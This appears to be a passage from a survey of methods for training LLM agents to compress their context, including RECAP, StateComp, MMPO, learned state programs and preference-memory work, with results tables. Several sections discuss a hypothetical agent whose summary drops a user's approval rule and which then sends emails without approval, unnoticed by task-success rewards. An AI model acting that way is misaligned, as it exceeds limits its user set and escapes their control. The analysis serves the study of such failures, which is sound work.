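One score for a whole attempt is a poor guide to which of its summaries helped. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, therefore add a measure of how much each summary changes what the agent does next. The agent continues from the summary, and the software calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each token with the context it had before compaction. The *behavior distortion* is

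D = Σ KL(probabilities given the summary ‖ probabilities given the earlier context),

where the sum covers the tokens the agent writes before the next compaction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of sending a reply and a 20% chance of showing a draft without the approval rule, and the reverse with the earlier context. If the choice is treated as a single token, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼ = 0.83.

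RECAP uses the distortion D to train both the compressor and the reader. The summary receives −D as a reward. Each later token receives the logarithm of the ratio of its probability given the earlier context to its probability given the summary. This value is +1.39 for showing a draft and −1.39 for sending, which teaches the agent to act as it would have with the earlier context. RECAP multiplies both signals by a weight λ and adds them to the usual advantage for completing the task.

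The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 300 research questions and 300 programming tasks. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus (research) and SWE-bench Verified (programming):

| Training | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Task success only | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |
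| None | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task success only | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |

RECAP closed about four-fifths of the gap to the longer context on research questions and half of it on programming. The research result is less certain, because RECAP's scores there had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs, nearly as large as its 4.6-point lead. The programming result depends on λ, and two of the four values tried did no better than training on task success alone.

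Rewarding the summaries alone lowered the research score by 1.5 points and raised the programming score by 1.1. Training only the later actions raised the research score by 2.1 points and the programming score by 0.3. The large gains came from training the compressor and the reader together.

### Learning when to compress and what to track

*StateComp* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) trains a model to decide when to compress past steps. For example, an error message matters while an agent is looking for a bug, but a summary can replace it once the agent has noted the cause. The researchers used a language model to help label past steps in recorded sessions as safe or unsafe to compress at each later point. A step counted as safe only if anything still needed from it was already elsewhere in the history. The researchers could use later events to change a label from "safe" to "unsafe", but not to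 justify a "safe" label. Only 6% of the 244,526 labels were "safe".

A small classifier learned to predict these labels from a language model's internal activity. A summary replaces any run of four or more consecutive steps that the classifier marks as safe, provided the run totals at least 1,000 tokens. On 260 programming, office, security and web tasks, this cut token use by 52%, while the average score went from 69.9 to 70.3. The classifier is weak. Given one safe and one unsafe step, it ranks the safe one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The summaries must therefore have kept most of what the tasks needed.

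Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reward memories that leave the model less uncertain. Their method, MMPO, keeps MemAgent's way of reading. After each update, the software asks the model how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing, and measures the average entropy of the tokens in its reply. The memory's reward is

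α × 1/(1 + e^entropy) + the score of the final answer,

where α sets the weight on certainty. Averaged over documents from 224,000 to 3.5 million tokens, MMPO scored about three points higher than MemAgent.

A model's belief can have low entropy and still be wrong. Suppose a memory has lost the approval rule, and the model therefore assigns 99% probability to the user not needing to approve emails. That belief has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but the truth has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. When Liu and colleagues asked the model for its final answer instead of its progress, accuracy fell below that of training on outcomes alone. They suggest that the model had learned to be confident before it had enough evidence.

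Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the written summary with a program:

new state = program(old state, latest observation, last action).

A language model proposes programs that reduce the agent's history to a small state, and the agent tries each one on practice tasks. The search changes and combines the better programs to find the smallest state that keeps at least 90% of the success rate achieved with the full history. In a household game, one program recorded where the agent was, what it was holding and where it had already looked. Over 254 test tasks of ten types, the agent succeeded 82% of the time with the programs and 80% with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. The programs cut the text it read by up to 71%. Finding them took 5,948 practice runs, and each works for only one type of task.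 For two types, the best program kept only the last 40 steps.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at answering a client's email, and an attempt scores 1 if the client gets a suitable reply. All eight succeed, but in three of them a summary dropped the rule that the agent must ask for approval before sending, and in two of those three the agent sent the reply without asking. Because all eight scores are the same, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing about the rule.

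If an unapproved email scores 0 instead, the two attempts that sent one have an advantage of −0.75 and the other six have 0.25. The agent can now learn to keep the rule, but slowly, because the attempt that lost the rule and asked anyway also gets 0.25.

None of these methods was tested on whether an agent broke a user's side constraints. The tests also protected the user's opening request from compression:

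| Method | What training favors | The user's opening request |
|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | Right answers | Stays outside the memory |
| ReSum | Right answers | Returns with each summary |
| RECAP | Task success and unchanged behavior | Returns after each compaction |
| StateComp | Correct labels for what is safe to compress | Seems to stay outside the steps it compresses |
| MMPO | Right answers and low uncertainty | Stays outside the memory, as in MemAgent |
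| Learned programs | Task success and a small state | Reaches the agent separately |

RECAP's results therefore can't show whether its compressor would have kept the original task prompt. When Chittepu and colleagues hid the part of the state that recorded the goal, success didn't measurably change, because the prompt already stated the goal. But on cleaning tasks, hiding the record of which objects were clean reduced success from 73% to 4%. Restoring the opening request also doesn't preserve rules that a user adds later, but a separate list, like the one ConPact's extractor keeps, can preserve both.

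RECAP's distortion can still penalize dropping a rule that doesn't count toward the task score. Chittepu and colleagues prove that an agent that behaves almost exactly as it would with the full history must also succeed almost as often. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent can succeed just as often while behaving differently. Requiring only success therefore allows a smaller memory, partly because the memory can leave out rules that don't count toward the score.

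The distortion only helps if the model would have followed the rule when given the earlier context, and models often don't. The rule also has to matter before the next compaction, because RECAP doesn't use later distortion to judge earlier summaries. If the first summary drops the rule, the context RECAP uses to judge the second summary won't contain it either. An unusual choice of words can add as much distortion as an unapproved email.

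Slipstream, by Chen and colleagues, makes a similar comparison while the agent keeps working from the full context. Another process writes the summary, and a judge model checks it against the two to four steps the agent has taken in the meantime. This raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. In programming tasks, 88% of the summary errors that affected the agent's behavior first did so within three steps. But a rule about sending email may not matter for weeks, so this check could easily miss that the summary dropped it.

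### Rewarding preferences directly

Other researchers reward an assistant for serving the user's preferences. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), an agent writes notes after working with a simulated user, and a judge model rewards notes that cover every preference the user enforced without inventing any. But if the assistant follows a preference from the start, the user may never need to enforce it, and the notes can then omit it without lowering the reward.

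*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) rewards a summary for how well a strong model can predict the user's actual choice from it. In their work on PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues reward replies that match a simulated user's recorded preference. Either reward favors keeping the approval rule only if some training example depends on it.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether a system remembers preferences in a later session, where simulated users can't complain. Its system violated far fewer preferences than a baseline did, but the scoring covered faults that software can easily check, such as excessive length or the wrong language. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) lets a system keep learning what to memorize while in use, from rewards that arrive in later sessions. These delayed rewards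 could penalize a system for losing a rule that doesn't matter until a later session.

There is less evidence on whether the gains carry over to new users. An earlier system, *RLPF* (2024), learned to write summaries of people's activity that help predict what they do next. On tasks and datasets it hadn't trained on, its summaries beat an untrained model's in 16 of 19 comparisons. This is encouraging because new datasets usually contain new people, but the system gained only slightly on one new type of task and not at all on another. The data came from films, books and local reviews, which show people's tastes but not the rules they set for an assistant.

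### Rereading the record

An assistant that keeps the raw record can recover anything the user said, including details that no training reward covered. In Colaco and Lahjouji's experiment, looking up the original text recovered far more facts than repeated summarizing did. None of the six trained systems reread its own history in these tests. StateComp saves the full record, but only for auditing.

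Rereading costs money at every decision, while training costs money mostly upfront. At $8 per million tokens, reading a record of 500,000 tokens costs $4, or 10 cents if the provider has cached it. A search that returns 2,000 tokens costs less than two cents, but an agent with no sign that a rule is missing has little reason to search. This may be one reason Salle and colleagues' agents scored no higher when they could open a file containing their full history.

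The same problem with rewards arises when training an agent to search more often. If the score counts only finished tasks, a search that prevents an unapproved email takes time without raising the score, so the agent may learn to stop searching.

Software can resend the user's messages to the model before every consequential action instead of relying on the agent's judgment. If the user has written 250 messages of 40 tokens each, resending all 10,000 tokens would cost eight cents per email without caching. The model would then see "Do nothing until I approve" even if every summary had dropped it, though seeing the instruction would not guarantee that the model followed it.
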